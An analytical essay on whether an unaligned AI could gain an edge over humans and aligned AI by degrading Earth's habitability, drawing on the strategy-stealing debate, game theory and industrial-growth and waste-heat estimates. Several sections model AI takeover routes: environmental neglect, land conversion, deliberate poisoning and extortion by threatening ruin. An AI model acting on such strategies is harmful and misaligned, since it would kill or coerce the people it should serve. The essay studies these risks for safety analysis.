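# Habitat asymmetry: whether AI systems gain by destroying an environment that only humans need

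## The claim and the assumption it challenges

Habitat asymmetry is the difference between what people and machines need from their surroundings, which means that the same damage hurts people more. People need breathable air, fresh water, food and temperatures within a narrow band, while machines can run in a vacuum, in deep cold and under the sea. The idea comes up in writing on the long-term risks of artificial intelligence (AI), where researchers ask what would happen if some AI systems pursued goals that nobody intended while others went on working for people. The systems with unintended goals might gain by letting industry ruin the environment, or by ruining it on purpose. Researchers disagree about whether that gain could decide the contest between these systems and the ones working for people, a question that arose as an exception to a more hopeful argument.

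### Why 99% of resources might keep 99% of the future

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano imagined a world in which unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and people control the other 99%. He asked whether people could hope that, on average across possible futures, at least 99% of the universe's resources would end up serving purposes they like.

Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined an AI system in another post, *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, as aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. An aligned AI can still misjudge a situation, just as a devoted human assistant can. An unaligned AI pursues goals that people did not intend. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano gave the stock example of a system that wants the world to contain a great many paperclips, while humanity wants human flourishing. A system can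 be unaligned in the sense that matters for the environment without hating anyone, if it is indifferent to whether people can live.

The hope of keeping 99% depends on a symmetry argument. Christiano took it from Jessica Taylor, who had worked on coalitions in games where the players divide a fixed total. If we divide the people into 99 groups, each with 1% of the world's resources and each as good at gaining influence as the unaligned AI, there are 100 equal players, and none has reason to expect less than the others. The 99 human groups together should therefore finish with about 99%.

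The argument depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that whatever an unaligned AI can do to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people of similar size with aligned AI can do too. If the unaligned AI makes money by trading, an aligned AI can trade in the same way and send the profits to the people it works for. If the unaligned AI builds solar farms and chip factories, the group can build them too. A majority can copy a minority more easily than the reverse, because some strategies, such as favouring partners who share one's values, work better for those whose values are common.

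Each side accumulates flexible influence, meaning resources and power that it can decide how to use later, such as money, computers, energy and military strength. Flexibility matters to people because they do not yet know what they want in the very long run. It also makes it possible for one side to copy the other. A system whose goal is paperclips and a system whose goal is human flourishing both need power plants first, and their plans differ only when they start to use what they have accumulated.

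Christiano meant the assumption as something to assume for the sake of an argument, for instance to show that a given alignment method would lead to an acceptable outcome. He did not assert that it is true. He explained this in the comments after the researcher Wei Dai objected that the word "assumption" suggested a settled premise, and he agreed that the separate research goal of making the assumption true deserved a better name. Others have questioned how well the mathematics of fixed-sum games fits a world in which players can destroy things as well as divide them. Exceptions to the assumption matter in practice because, in those cases, building aligned AI as capable as its rivals would not be enough to protect people's share.

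### Human fragility

Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail. The claim about habitats comes from the fourth, which he called "human fragility". An unaligned AI could gain an advantage by "trashing natural ecosystems that humans rely on".

An aligned AI could copy this strategy by building the same dirty factories and releasing the same gases. Its hardware would survive as well as the other side's, but the people it serves would not. Better engineering of the AI would not remove this weakness, because the weakness comes from the AI's need to protect people.

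That weakness can disadvantage people in two ways. They may hold their own industry back to keep the environment livable, and the growth rate they give up is the growth cost of restraint. They may also have to spend resources shielding themselves from damage the other side causes, which their own restraint does not prevent because both sides share one atmosphere.

Christiano added the caveat that machines depend on complex infrastructure of their own. A computer that tolerates bad air still needs electricity, cooling, spare parts and new chips, and people now run most of the industries that provide them. This dependence would end only with a self-sufficient machine industry, in which mines, power plants, factories and robots could maintain and copy themselves without people. Before then, an AI that made the Earth unlivable would also cut off its own supplies, and people might be less fragile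 than the machines.

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger listed what a human body requires: oxygen, liquid water, tolerable pressure, temperature and radiation, an absence of many poisonous compounds, and complex digestible food. A large enough change in any of these is fatal. Engineers can already design machines for the sea floor, space and Mars, where people cannot survive without life support. Critch and Krueger then considered what they call prepotent AI, meaning AI whose deployment transforms the whole Earth in a way that people can neither stop nor reverse. They argued that most possible states of the Earth would kill us, so a transformation that nobody had steered towards safety would probably end in one of them, much as a planet picked at random would probably be uninhabitable.

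Their conclusion is about an AI that people can no longer stop. It gives a reason to expect such an AI to leave the Earth unlivable, but no reason to think that an AI would become unstoppable through its ability to do so. The claim against strategy-stealing needs this further step, because people still hold 99% of everything in Christiano's starting case, and the damage has to be what makes them lose their lead.

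### Neglect, conversion and poisoning

An AI could make the Earth unlivable by three routes, which call for different means and different evidence.

Neglect is the route in which pollution and heat build up as side effects of industry that nobody cleans up. Heat sets a limit even for clean factories, because nearly all the energy that industry and computers use becomes waste heat. The habitat limit is the level of industrial activity on Earth beyond which people can no longer live in the open. The warning people would get depends on the doubling time, which is how long a growing stock of machines or output takes to double. An industry at 1% of the habitat limit is fewer than seven doublings away from it, which is more than six years if the doubling time is a year, but less than seven months if it is a month.

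In a 2023 comment, Christiano judged that industrial by-products that wreck the climate were a more important and more plausible danger than the grander engineering projects others had described. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), also treated the by-products of industrial expansion as the most likely cause of death if AI systems held all the power and had no motive to keep people alive. Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes this kind of neglect in a "production web" of automated companies, whose combined activity ends humanity although no single company is the cause.

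John Clark Levin, responding to Greenblatt, argued that people would fight back, and that industrial growth could kill them passively only if they had lost all power almost at once. This objection is strong where growth is slow and the damage visible, but it weakens as growth speeds up. It also applies to Christiano's starting case, in which a rival has 1% of the world's industry. That rival would cause roughly 1% of the world's pollution, unless its factories were far dirtier than everyone else's. It would have to grow large before its neglect could cause global harm, and in the meantime the holders of the other 99% could act against it.

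Conversion means putting land, sunlight and matter to other uses. Nicholas Carlini, in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, summarised a common version of the fear, in which AI systems need more energy, cover the farmland with solar panels and leave people to starve. Nate Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), made the general argument that living things contain usable energy and useful atoms, which an indifferent AI would take whenever the gain outweighed the effort of collecting them. It would do so even if there were richer sources elsewhere, because it could harvest both. If it enclosed the Sun to capture its output, the Earth would freeze whether or not the AI had any use for what lived there. Soares recalled that burning the living matter on a square metre of the Earth gives about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, but warned that he had not checked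 the figure for years. Christiano replied that this energy would speed development only slightly, a "rounding error" compared with the time an AI saves by not having to keep the planet habitable.

Neglect and conversion have different remedies, though writers often treat both as industrial expansion. A factory owner can filter exhaust at some expense and keep the factory. But a field under solar panels cannot also grow wheat at full yield, so disputes over conversion are about who owns the land and the light.

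In poisoning, an AI deliberately damages the environment to hurt people, either as an attack or as a threat to make them give way. Soares gave a motive: people who have built one powerful AI could build another, and removing them may be easier than guarding against whatever they build next. Christiano thought weak AI systems were especially likely to kill during a takeover, since they might have to carry out threats or might find no other way to make sure that people were harmless. Greenblatt likewise expected more deaths from takeover itself where the AI systems were less powerful. Poisoning might not require a huge industry, which makes it the natural route for a party that starts with 1%. But it gains the AI nothing by itself and invites retaliation, and an attack meant to be decisive would have to reach people on every continent, although a threat would only have to be believed.

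### Four claims in one

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that each step in an AI catastrophe scenario needs its own evidence, and that support for one step does not carry over to the others. The claim that habitat asymmetry gives unaligned AI a decisive advantage depends on four such steps, all of which must hold: machines must tolerate conditions that people cannot, making the environment uninhabitable for people must benefit the machines, the benefit must be large enough to decide the contest, and people must be unable to make up for it easily.

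The robots on Mars are good evidence that individual machines can operate where humans could not survive unprotected. There is much less evidence that industry could do the same. Those robots were built in factories on Earth by people who needed breathable air. Whether industry could operate in such conditions depends on how much chip plants, power stations and supply chains still need clean water, a mild climate or human workers.

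Game theory can help show when damaging a shared environment leaves the one who causes the damage better off relative to a rival, and when it only makes everyone poorer or provokes a response. Economic history offers cases to test this against, including firms that avoided the cost of pollution control and armies that destroyed the land their enemies lived on. Whether anyone could poison the environment on a global scale is a further question for chemistry, climate physics and ecology.

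The published disagreement is sharpest over the size of the gain. Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth livable would delay an AI's development by "more like a month than a year". He added that the delay would be hours or days on the views common at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works. Greenblatt put the delay from keeping people alive at probably under a month and very likely under a year. These are informed guesses, and neither author offered a calculation. Such a delay is trivial for an AI with no rivals, which Greenblatt reckoned would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. The same delay could be serious in a contest between equals. Christiano named conflict between powerful AI systems as the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, because a lead of a few days does little for society as a whole but may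 win one party a much larger share. Soares did not expect drawn-out fights over resources, and attributed the disagreement to different views about how easily a single AI could gain a decisive advantage.

The effect of restraint depends heavily on the starting point. Suppose both sides double their industry every month and restraint sets people back by one month. An unaligned AI that began with half of all industry then holds two thirds, while one that began with 1% holds about 2%. If industry doubles once a year instead, the same one-month delay raises the 1% share to only about 1.06%. To draw level from 1%, the AI must complete between six and seven more doublings than people do. If restraint made people's industry grow 10% more slowly throughout, the AI would need about 66 doublings to catch up, which would multiply its industry nearly a hundred billion billion times. The Earth would run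 out of room long before that. From Christiano's starting point, a modest slowdown from restraint therefore cannot decide the contest. Deciding it would take a very large slowdown, a contest that is already close, or direct harm to people. Which of these is realistic depends partly on the habitat limit and on doubling times.

The claim could fail, even if its other three parts are true, if people can compensate cheaply for the loss of their environment. They might move into closed life support, sealed systems that recycle air, water and food, or they might move themselves or their heaviest industry off the Earth. Greenblatt ranked the options of an AI that cared slightly about people. Preserving the Earth costs the most, keeping people alive in shelters costs less, and keeping them only as digital copies of their minds costs the least. People protecting themselves would also have to bear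 the cost of preserving the Earth or building shelters, and do so while competing. The best evidence on these costs comes from experiments with sealed habitats and engineering studies of space projects. The number of people sheltered matters as much as the cost per person. A refuge for a few thousand might be enough to keep human control over aligned AI and the influence it holds, but it would leave billions outside.

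## When damage to a shared environment pays: the game theory

The hope that people with 99% of the world's resources could keep 99% of the future rests on a theorem that Jessica Taylor proved in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. The theorem holds only for contests with certain features, one of which is missing when one side needs a livable Earth and the other does not.

### Taylor's theorems

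Taylor considered games in which each player chooses an action and the rules divide a fixed prize. No share is negative and the shares always add up to one, so she called the games unit-sum. The division may also depend on a fact about the world that nobody knows in advance. A game is symmetric if the shares don't depend on who the players are, so two players who swap actions also swap shares.

Her main theorem is that a coalition of at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above one, can secure an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k if it knows how the other players choose their actions. This holds whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. The expected share is an average over everything left to chance. For k = 100, a coalition of at least 99% of the players can secure an expected share of at least 99%.

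The proof makes the earlier division into equal groups precise. Each of the coalition's k − 1 groups picks its actions by the same method as the opponents, independently of the other groups. By symmetry, all k sides then have equal prospects, so the opponents can expect at most 1/k. The groups do not have to coordinate, which is useful because a small alliance can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse.

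A majority cannot always do better than this, and the share of the prize it can guarantee itself may be smaller than its share of the players. Suppose five players each pick red or blue. Everyone who picked the more popular colour pays a dollar, and the other players divide the total. Two players who agree to pick different colours will beat the other three, whatever those three pick. When the game is rescaled so that the shares add up to one, a coalition with 60% of the players can guarantee itself at most half the prize.

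Taylor also showed that some symmetric games favor majorities far more. In her example, the players who choose the most popular number share the whole prize. If a majority agrees on a random number, outsiders have to guess it, and with enough numbers to choose from, they get almost nothing. A small side therefore has no general method for protecting its share, and an AI with 1% would need a special advantage just to be sure of keeping it.

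Taylor warned that copying is harder in real life than in the game because the best way to gain resources depends on one's position. For example, a mining company cannot dig the mine its rival is already digging. Christiano answered a similar worry by saying that he pictured an aligned AI using whatever procedure the unaligned AI had used to find its strategy and applying that procedure to its own position, rather than watching its rival and imitating it.

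### Where the symmetry breaks

A game between two players with equal resources shows how habitat asymmetry affects the theorem. Each player chooses clean or dirty industry, and if either chooses dirty, the open air becomes unbreathable. If neither player needs the air, dirty industry changes nothing, each can expect half the prize, and the theorem applies. If both need it, dirty industry leaves them both with nothing, so the game is still symmetric but the shares no longer add up to one. If only one needs it, dirty industry gives the whole prize to the other. The shares still add up to one, but swapping the players' actions no longer swaps their shares, and the player that needs the air destroys itself if it copies the winning action.

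The asymmetric game differs from ordinary pollution, where the polluters also need clean air. Lukas Finnveden, commenting on Christiano's post, noted that small groups have less reason to contribute to public goods, although they benefit as much as anyone. A firm with 1% of the world's industry pays the whole cost of its own filters and gets perhaps 1% of the benefit, so it may leave them out even though its owners need clean air. An agreement can solve this problem, because every firm would prefer that all of them fit filters. An AI indifferent to the air gains nothing from such an agreement, so people would have to compensate it for taking part or force it to.

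*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* similarly argues that an AI's power (its flexible influence over the future) might rise if all humans were dead, while humanity's could not. As a remedy, the essay proposes copying ways of thinking instead of actions, so that people learn the reasoning an AI would use to find a clever way to kill them. This would help people foresee an attack and perhaps block it, but it would not give them an equivalent attack unless the same reasoning also revealed a weakness in the machines.

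Copying could also destroy what people were competing for. Wei Dai suggested that an unaligned AI might use up resources that people value to obtain resources that it values, and that an aligned AI copying it would do the same before people had worked out what they wanted. He immediately withdrew the objection, because Christiano had proposed copying only for an interim period of perhaps a thousand years, during which most of the universe's resources would remain untouched. That answer works for distant galaxies, but a fast-growing industry would reach the Earth's forests, fisheries and climate at the start of that period, so Dai's objection still applies to the habitat.

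### The cost of growing more slowly

The simplest way to measure how far symmetry fails is to compare growth rates. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives the example of two investment firms that start with $50 each. One triples its money every year and the other doubles it. In the long run, the faster firm owns nearly everything. It would have 98% after ten years, but only because the gap between tripling and doubling is so large.

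An illustrative calculation, not taken from any published model, shows how restraint might erode people's lead over an unaligned AI. Suppose people start with 99 units of industry and the AI with 1. The AI's industry grows at a continuous rate g, and people's industry grows at g − c, where c is the reduction in their growth rate caused by restraint. After t years the ratio of people's industry to the AI's is 99 × e^(−ct), so the two are equal after ln(99)/c years, or about 4.6/c. The common growth rate g cancels out, so fast growth does not by itself help the AI catch up.

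If restraint lowers the annual growth rate by two percentage points, the AI catches up after about 230 years. If restraint lowers the rate by a tenth of its value, the AI needs the 66 doublings mentioned earlier, and the Earth has no room for that many. If there is room for only ten, the ratio moves from 99:1 to about 99:2, and the AI ends with 2% of the total.

The table extends the calculation to higher costs. It measures time in doublings of the AI's industry, so the results hold whether a doubling takes a year or a month.

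| Part of the growth rate lost to restraint | Doublings the AI needs to draw level | AI's share after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66.3 | 2% |
| 25% | 26.5 | 5% |
| 50% | 13.3 | 24% |
| 100% | 6.6 | 91% |

The AI would catch up with people within ten doublings only if restraint cut people's growth rate by about two thirds. Filters and cleaner fuels would have to be extraordinarily expensive to slow growth that much. The last row, in which people's growth stops, needs a different explanation.

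### A hard limit for one side only

People might stop growing because they had reached the habitat limit. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that people can live in the open as long as industry on Earth uses no more energy than 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, while machines can keep expanding to about 100%. The 1% is a round number, and the real limit depends on how the climate responds to waste heat. Both sides grow at the same rate until their combined industry reaches the 1% limit, with people using 0.99% and the AI 0.01%.

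People then stop, and the AI continues. It has about a quarter of all industry after five doublings, matches people's share after 6.6, and fills the remaining room after about 13. By then its share has risen from 1% to 99%, although it never grew faster than it did before people stopped.

Each time one side doubles, the ratio between the two sides changes a little if the other side is growing more slowly, and doubles if the other side has stopped. The final shares hardly depend on where the AI began. If it had started with 0.1% of industry, it would have needed a little over three more doublings to end with the same 99%. The shares depend mainly on how far machines can expand beyond the point where people must stop. The AI would finish with about 90% if machines could expand to only ten times the habitat limit, and with about half if they could reach only twice the limit.

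The AI gets its 99% in this example only if people die or, oddly, go on respecting the habitat limit after it no longer protects them. The limit applies to the combined industry of both sides, so to keep the Earth livable people would have to close their own plants to make room for the AI's, not just stop growing. After 6.6 doublings the AI's industry alone reaches the limit, and from then on people could not save the open environment even by closing everything they had. If they had shelters ready and resumed growth at that moment, the two sides would be about equal and would finish with about half each. If people had recognised at the beginning that the AI would not stop, they could have moved into shelters and kept growing, which would have preserved their 99% but lost them the Earth as a place to live in the open.

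The calculation also leaves out resistance. After five doublings, people still have three times as much industry as the AI, and they could use it to shut the AI down.

The model also leaves out growth in space. The habitat limit restricts only the heat that industry releases on Earth, so people could keep expanding elsewhere without harming themselves. Because the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, a lead on Earth might matter little once both sides could build beyond it. But that lead could be decisive if the first side to leave could stop the other from following.

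### Damage as an attack

An AI that does not want to wait for 13 doublings can try to shrink the other side's resources instead. In a contest for shares, an attack helps the attacker whenever it destroys a larger fraction of the victim's resources than of the attacker's. An AI might accept the loss of some of its own resources if it valued them mainly as a means of claiming a much larger prize later, but not if it only wanted to keep as much as possible of what it already had.

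Suppose an attack destroys half of the AI's industry and 90% of people's. If the two sides were equal before, the AI now has 83% of what remains. If the AI began with 1% of all industry, it now has less than 5%. Even an attack that left its own industry intact would have to destroy 99% of people's industry to make the two sides equal, so almost any amount of property damage is too little for a small attacker to catch up.

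It may be easier to kill people than to destroy their property. Poisoned air would kill them and leave their power stations and computers running. The outcome would then depend on what aligned AI does when the people it serves are dead. Christiano thought this was the deeper problem, because "do what this human wants" is a simple description of a goal only while the human is there to consult. He thought storing people and reviving them later could work as an extreme measure, but that it almost certainly would not be necessary, and that most people would be very unhappy with a world where it was. An aligned AI that still had some living or stored people to serve could keep all its factories and its ability to strike back. In that case, the attacker would have killed billions of people without gaining much influence.

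Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued that the technology behind such an attack would also provide a defence. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), his reply to a scenario of very rapid AI progress, he wrote that if the strongest AI could turn the world's forests and fields into factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest could equip people's buildings with sensors, lamps and filters by then. This is a good argument against scenarios in which industry advances rapidly while people's homes stay the same. It assumes that the second-strongest AI is not far behind and works for people. It is also stronger against slow conversion than against a surprise attack, because the attacker chooses the day and the filters must already be in place. Filtered air also would not replace the food from the lost fields.

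Because surprise is an advantage, some critics compare strategy-stealing to a duel in which the slower gunman plans to copy his opponent's first shot. Defenders of the assumption answer that it means an equally good plan was available to both sides from the start, not that one side can copy the other's plan after it has been carried out. This is true of the duel, since either gunman could have fired first, but it is true of poisoning the air only if people have something equally effective to use against machines, such as an attack on their power supply or on the plants that make their chips.

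### Threats against the environment

An AI could also gain from being able to ruin the environment, even if it never does so. Dai described a game that shows how. Two players compete, and at most one can win. Each values its own victory at 3 and ruin for both at 0. The careful player values the other's victory at 2, while the reckless player values it at 0. The careful player moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives it a 60% chance of victory and a 40% chance of ruin for both. If it passes, the reckless player gets the same three options. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

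We can solve the game by working backwards from the reckless player's turn. It would press the button, because a 60% chance of 3 is worth 1.8 and passing is worth 1.5. The careful player can foresee this, so passing is worth 1.2 to it, while pressing the button first is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2. It therefore surrenders at once, and nobody presses the button. The careful player's position gets weaker the more it minds ruin relative to losing.

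People would be in the careful player's position if an AI could make the Earth unlivable and they could live tolerably under its rule. But if they valued the AI's victory at less than 1.8, they would do better to press the button, which here means fighting despite the risk of ruin. If they expected the AI's victory to kill them, surrender would be worth nothing. So the AI can extort something by threatening the environment only if it also convinces people that it will leave the environment alone if they give in. An AI that would ruin the Earth anyway as its industry grew could not honestly promise that.

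The threat must also be credible. People must believe that the AI could do the damage, would survive it, and would go through with it if they refused, even though doing so might gain it nothing. An AI that still needed power plants and chip factories run by people would harm itself by carrying out the threat. An AI with a self-sufficient machine industry would lose little, so its threat would be more believable than the same threat from a human government.

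A threat can work even if people think the AI probably won't carry it out. Suppose people hold 99 units, the AI demands 10, and they might lose everything if they refuse. If they care only about their expected holdings, they should give in once they put the chance of ruin above about 10%. Giving in would also show the AI that threats work, so people should then expect another demand. They could improve their position by preparing shelters, which would reduce their potential losses, or by destroying the AI's means of attack before it makes a demand.

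Ryan Greenblatt did not think examples like Dai's made strategy-stealing useless. If researchers had almost completely solved alignment, he replied, the contest would be close to unit-sum for those who care mainly about the very long run, because no one could destroy most of the resources they care about. He allowed for a few exceptions and granted that people might have to take very unpleasant steps to defend themselves, such as living in a bunker sealed against germs. Dai objected that the mere possibility of a war that destroyed much of those resources would favor whoever was more willing to risk it. Greenblatt's reply offers little comfort to anyone who cares about ordinary life on Earth, which a threat against the environment puts at risk.

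### The dispute over the assumption

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees that proportional shares would follow from the strategy-stealing assumption, but he rejects the assumption. He wrote that unaligned AI systems could harm people and their aligned AI by causing wars, pandemics and food shortages, or by removing all the oxygen from the atmosphere, and that people could do much less of this in return. He added that people quarrel among themselves, follow restrictive laws and customs, and might make their AI less capable to make it safer. Byrnes thought Christiano described these problems well but drew the wrong conclusion from them. He would have called the assumption "more-or-less totally false" and stopped spending time on it.

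Christiano conceded that there was no clean argument for the assumption, but thought it plausible enough to use as a default while researchers looked for ways it could fail. He said that anyone who found enough failures might eventually give it up. He also agreed with Dai that people who want a barren universe would have an advantage, similar to the one that comes from human fragility. He and Byrnes therefore agree that some harms work in only one direction, but disagree about how much those harms matter. A poll attached to the post asked readers how likely it was that the assumption is a good enough approximation to act on. Most respondents were closer to Byrnes, who answered 20%, and the median of the 23 answers was 28%. The respondents were volunteers judging the assumption as a whole, so we can infer little from the poll about the environment in particular.

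The best answer to Byrnes is that a majority can defeat a minority without copying it. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, wrote in his summary of Christiano's argument that people who control 99% of resources could do better than proportional shares by coordinating to shut down any unaligned AI. In the hard-limit example, they would have several doublings in which to do it.

Byrnes argued in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) that good AGIs (artificial general intelligences, which are about as capable as people across most tasks) would fail to stop bad ones in many scenarios. Attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust the good systems enough to let them act, and the defenders may lack resources. He thought better cybersecurity, global coordination and a more resilient society were unlikely to be enough. The remaining options he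 saw were extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI or relying on friendly systems that people could no longer correct.

The majority's size helps more against some kinds of damage than others. Neglect and conversion would take many doublings, all visible to a majority that could intervene. But people could not use their 99% against a hidden group preparing a poison, because they would not know it existed. Christiano's position is therefore much more persuasive for neglect and conversion than for poisoning, where the dispute is over whether anyone could secretly prepare a large enough attack.

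Shah thought that people who held 99% of resources would probably keep their share if they had solved alignment and did not fight among themselves. He was puzzled about how the world would get into that position. In the scenarios that worried him, developers fail to solve alignment but deploy their systems anyway, and unaligned AI ends up with most of the resources, so people have no majority with which to stop it.

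## How much industry the Earth can carry before people cannot live on it

Industry would have to grow about sixtyfold before its waste heat warmed the Earth by roughly 2 °C. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, estimate that world energy use has grown by a little over 2% a year since 1964. At that rate, a sixtyfold increase would take about 190 years. Some researchers think that industry without human workers could double every year, in which case it would take about six years. Estimates of such fast growth are less certain than the heat estimate, which rests on well-understood physics, because no such economy exists yet.

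### How fast automated industry could double

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) gives two rough estimates of how quickly robots could multiply once AI could control them as well as people control their own bodies. The estimates assume today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI labour.

One estimate of how fast industry could grow compares the value of factories with what they produce each year. In 2022 US manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If factories made only more factories and machines, they would produce their own value in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar shortened this to a year or less because they expected AI management to make factories two to four times as productive.

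The other estimate is based on how long a robot takes to pay for itself. A humanoid robot that costs about $100,000 and works day and night could do about $240,000 worth of work a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. Including the new factories that new robots need raises the estimate to between one and two years, and savings on human designers and managers lower it to about one year. The authors trusted this method less, and their appendix ends with a looser figure of "a few years".

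Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, made a more detailed calculation in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder used the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, and companion tables of the machines and buildings each industry owns. If every industry grows at the same rate g and nobody consumes anything, then x = Ax + Dx + gKx, where x is the list of all industries' outputs and, per unit of output, A is the inputs they use up, D is the replacement of worn-out equipment and K is the equipment they need. The maximum growth rate is the value of g that solves this equation with every output positive.

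Binder's longer account, *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, adds obstacles one at a time. These are his results for factories that run around the clock except for realistic maintenance stops.

| Obstacles included so far | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None: labour costs nothing | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Dearer mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months |
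| Delays in building and delivery | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Some output goes to consumers | 0.32 | 26 months |

The calculation assumes no new technology except what is needed to replace human workers, and an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy produces too many services and too little machinery to switch to that mix at once, as Binder explains in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*. He expects electricity generation to take about four years to double once and another two to double again.

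Critics doubt that automation would be complete. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that "weak links" in production restrain explosive growth. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other tasks could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. He expects machines to be able to do the remaining tasks by then. If they could not, and energy use had grown in step with production, industry would stop growing at about a third of the level that brings 2 °C of warming. A small share of work that only people can do might therefore keep the Earth livable.

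Reinvestment is another weak point. *The Industrial Explosion* assumes that owners reinvest everything, as one author acknowledged in the comments. People now reinvest about 20% of output, and if that continued, doublings would take five times as long. Binder thinks the present rate is a poor guide, because extra factories are useless today without workers to staff them. He calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, and he expects competition to push owners to reinvest more than that. Grilo (2026), introducing *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, judged that Binder had shown that an industrial explosion is possible but had said "very little about its likelihood". That criticism is fair, because the likelihood depends on whether AI can do the work.

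Growth could also speed up. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. They calculated that doublings might eventually take days or hours, but they started from fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots and allowed a billionfold increase. Industry as a whole has room for far fewer doublings. Going from today's energy use to 10^16 watts, near the top of what the climate could bear, takes nine. If the first takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every third, all nine take a little over five years, and the last three take three months each.

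### What clean power costs in growth

Binder's figures also allow an estimate of how much industrial growth would slow without fossil fuels. In his first calculation, switching to solar power and batteries at the prices projected for 2030 lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.45, a 43% drop. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, with slightly different assumptions and present-day solar farms, the rate falls from 1.15 to 0.48, a 58% drop.

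These losses are large enough to matter in a contest. Suppose an unaligned AI starts with 1% of industry and burns fossil fuels while everyone else uses solar power. After its industry doubled ten times, it would hold between 17% and 36% of the total. That would take six to nine years, which gives everyone else time to stop it. Still, Binder's figures weaken the case for treating clean energy as a minor handicap.

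The handicap of giving up coal might not last. Today's solar farms take about a year to produce as much energy as it took to build them, largely because they are designed to survive 25 years outdoors. Binder sketched a system of thin panels, power lines and batteries designed to last one year, which would repay its energy in about ten days. After adding the factories and shipping delays, he found that such a power supply could double in ten days to a month. With this technology, people would lose little or nothing by giving up coal.

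He allowed for decades of engineering progress, and some of the materials are not yet produced on a large scale. He also thought that robots and computer chips, with their long supply chains, might hold back the rest of the economy. If they kept up and the whole economy doubled every three weeks, it would grow sixtyfold in about four months.

### From watts to degrees

The Earth can lose waste heat only by radiating it into space, as the physics blog Do the Math explains. To radiate more, the planet has to get warmer.

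According to Nachtrieb and Smith, the Earth receives about 5.47 million exajoules of sunlight a year (an exajoule is 10^18 joules), or an average of 1.73×10^17 watts. It reflects 30% of this and absorbs the other 1.2×10^17 watts, which is 238 watts per square metre of the planet's surface. They put human energy use at 633 exajoules a year, which is 2×10^13 watts, or 0.04 watts per square metre.

One per cent of absorbed sunlight is 1.2×10^15 watts, about 60 times what people use now. Industry's energy use would reach that level after just under six doublings, and would then add 2.4 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface.

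The simplest way to convert this into a temperature is with the Stefan–Boltzmann law, under which the power a body radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. To radiate 1% more heat, the Earth must become about a quarter of 1% hotter, which is 0.7 °C at its average surface temperature of about 288 kelvin (15 °C).

That figure is too low because it leaves out feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice uncovers darker ground and sea. Climate scientists usually expect a doubling of carbon dioxide, which traps nearly 4 watts per square metre, to eventually warm the surface by about 3 °C. That is almost 0.8 °C for each extra watt per square metre, so 2.4 watts per square metre would warm the surface by about 2 °C.

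| Industry's power (watts) | Share of absorbed sunlight | Doublings from today | Warming without feedbacks | Warming with usual feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×10^13 (today) | 0.02% | 0 | 0.01 °C | 0.03 °C |
| 1.2×10^15 | 1% | 6 | 0.7 °C | 2 °C |
| 1.2×10^16 | 10% | 9 | 7 °C | 18 °C (unreliable) |
| 1.2×10^17 | 100% | 13 | 54 °C | no useful estimate |

The linear rule fails somewhere before 10%. Scientists derived it from warming of a few degrees, and feedbacks change as the climate warms. Ice stops amplifying the warming once it has melted, while water vapour amplifies it more. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2018) gives 7 °C of warming at 1.2×10^16 watts and 12 °C at 2.2×10^16, but its calculation holds the Earth's reflectivity and greenhouse effect constant, so the real warming would almost certainly be greater.

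A reasonable range for the habitat limit is 10^15 to 10^16 watts, or between six and nine doublings from today. Two degrees on top of the warming from greenhouse gases would do great harm, but most people could still live outdoors. At 7 °C, some hot and humid regions would have days when sweating no longer cooled the body, and even healthy people resting in the shade would die. At 12 °C, such days would reach most of the places where people now live. If the usual climate feedbacks held that far, industrial heat equal to only about 4% of absorbed sunlight would cause 7 °C of warming. If industry doubles every year, it would go from the bottom of the range to the top in little more than three years.

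Warming would also lag behind growth, because the oceans heat up slowly. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) uses a figure of 4.76×10^23 joules to warm the climate system by one degree. An industry that doubled every year would have released only about an eighth of that by the time its heat output reached 1% of absorbed sunlight. The oceans' upper layers would be about 0.1 °C warmer, with most of the 2 °C still to come. Land would warm sooner, especially near the factories. People would have to act on a calculation before they felt the heat, although they would almost certainly notice sixty times as much industry.

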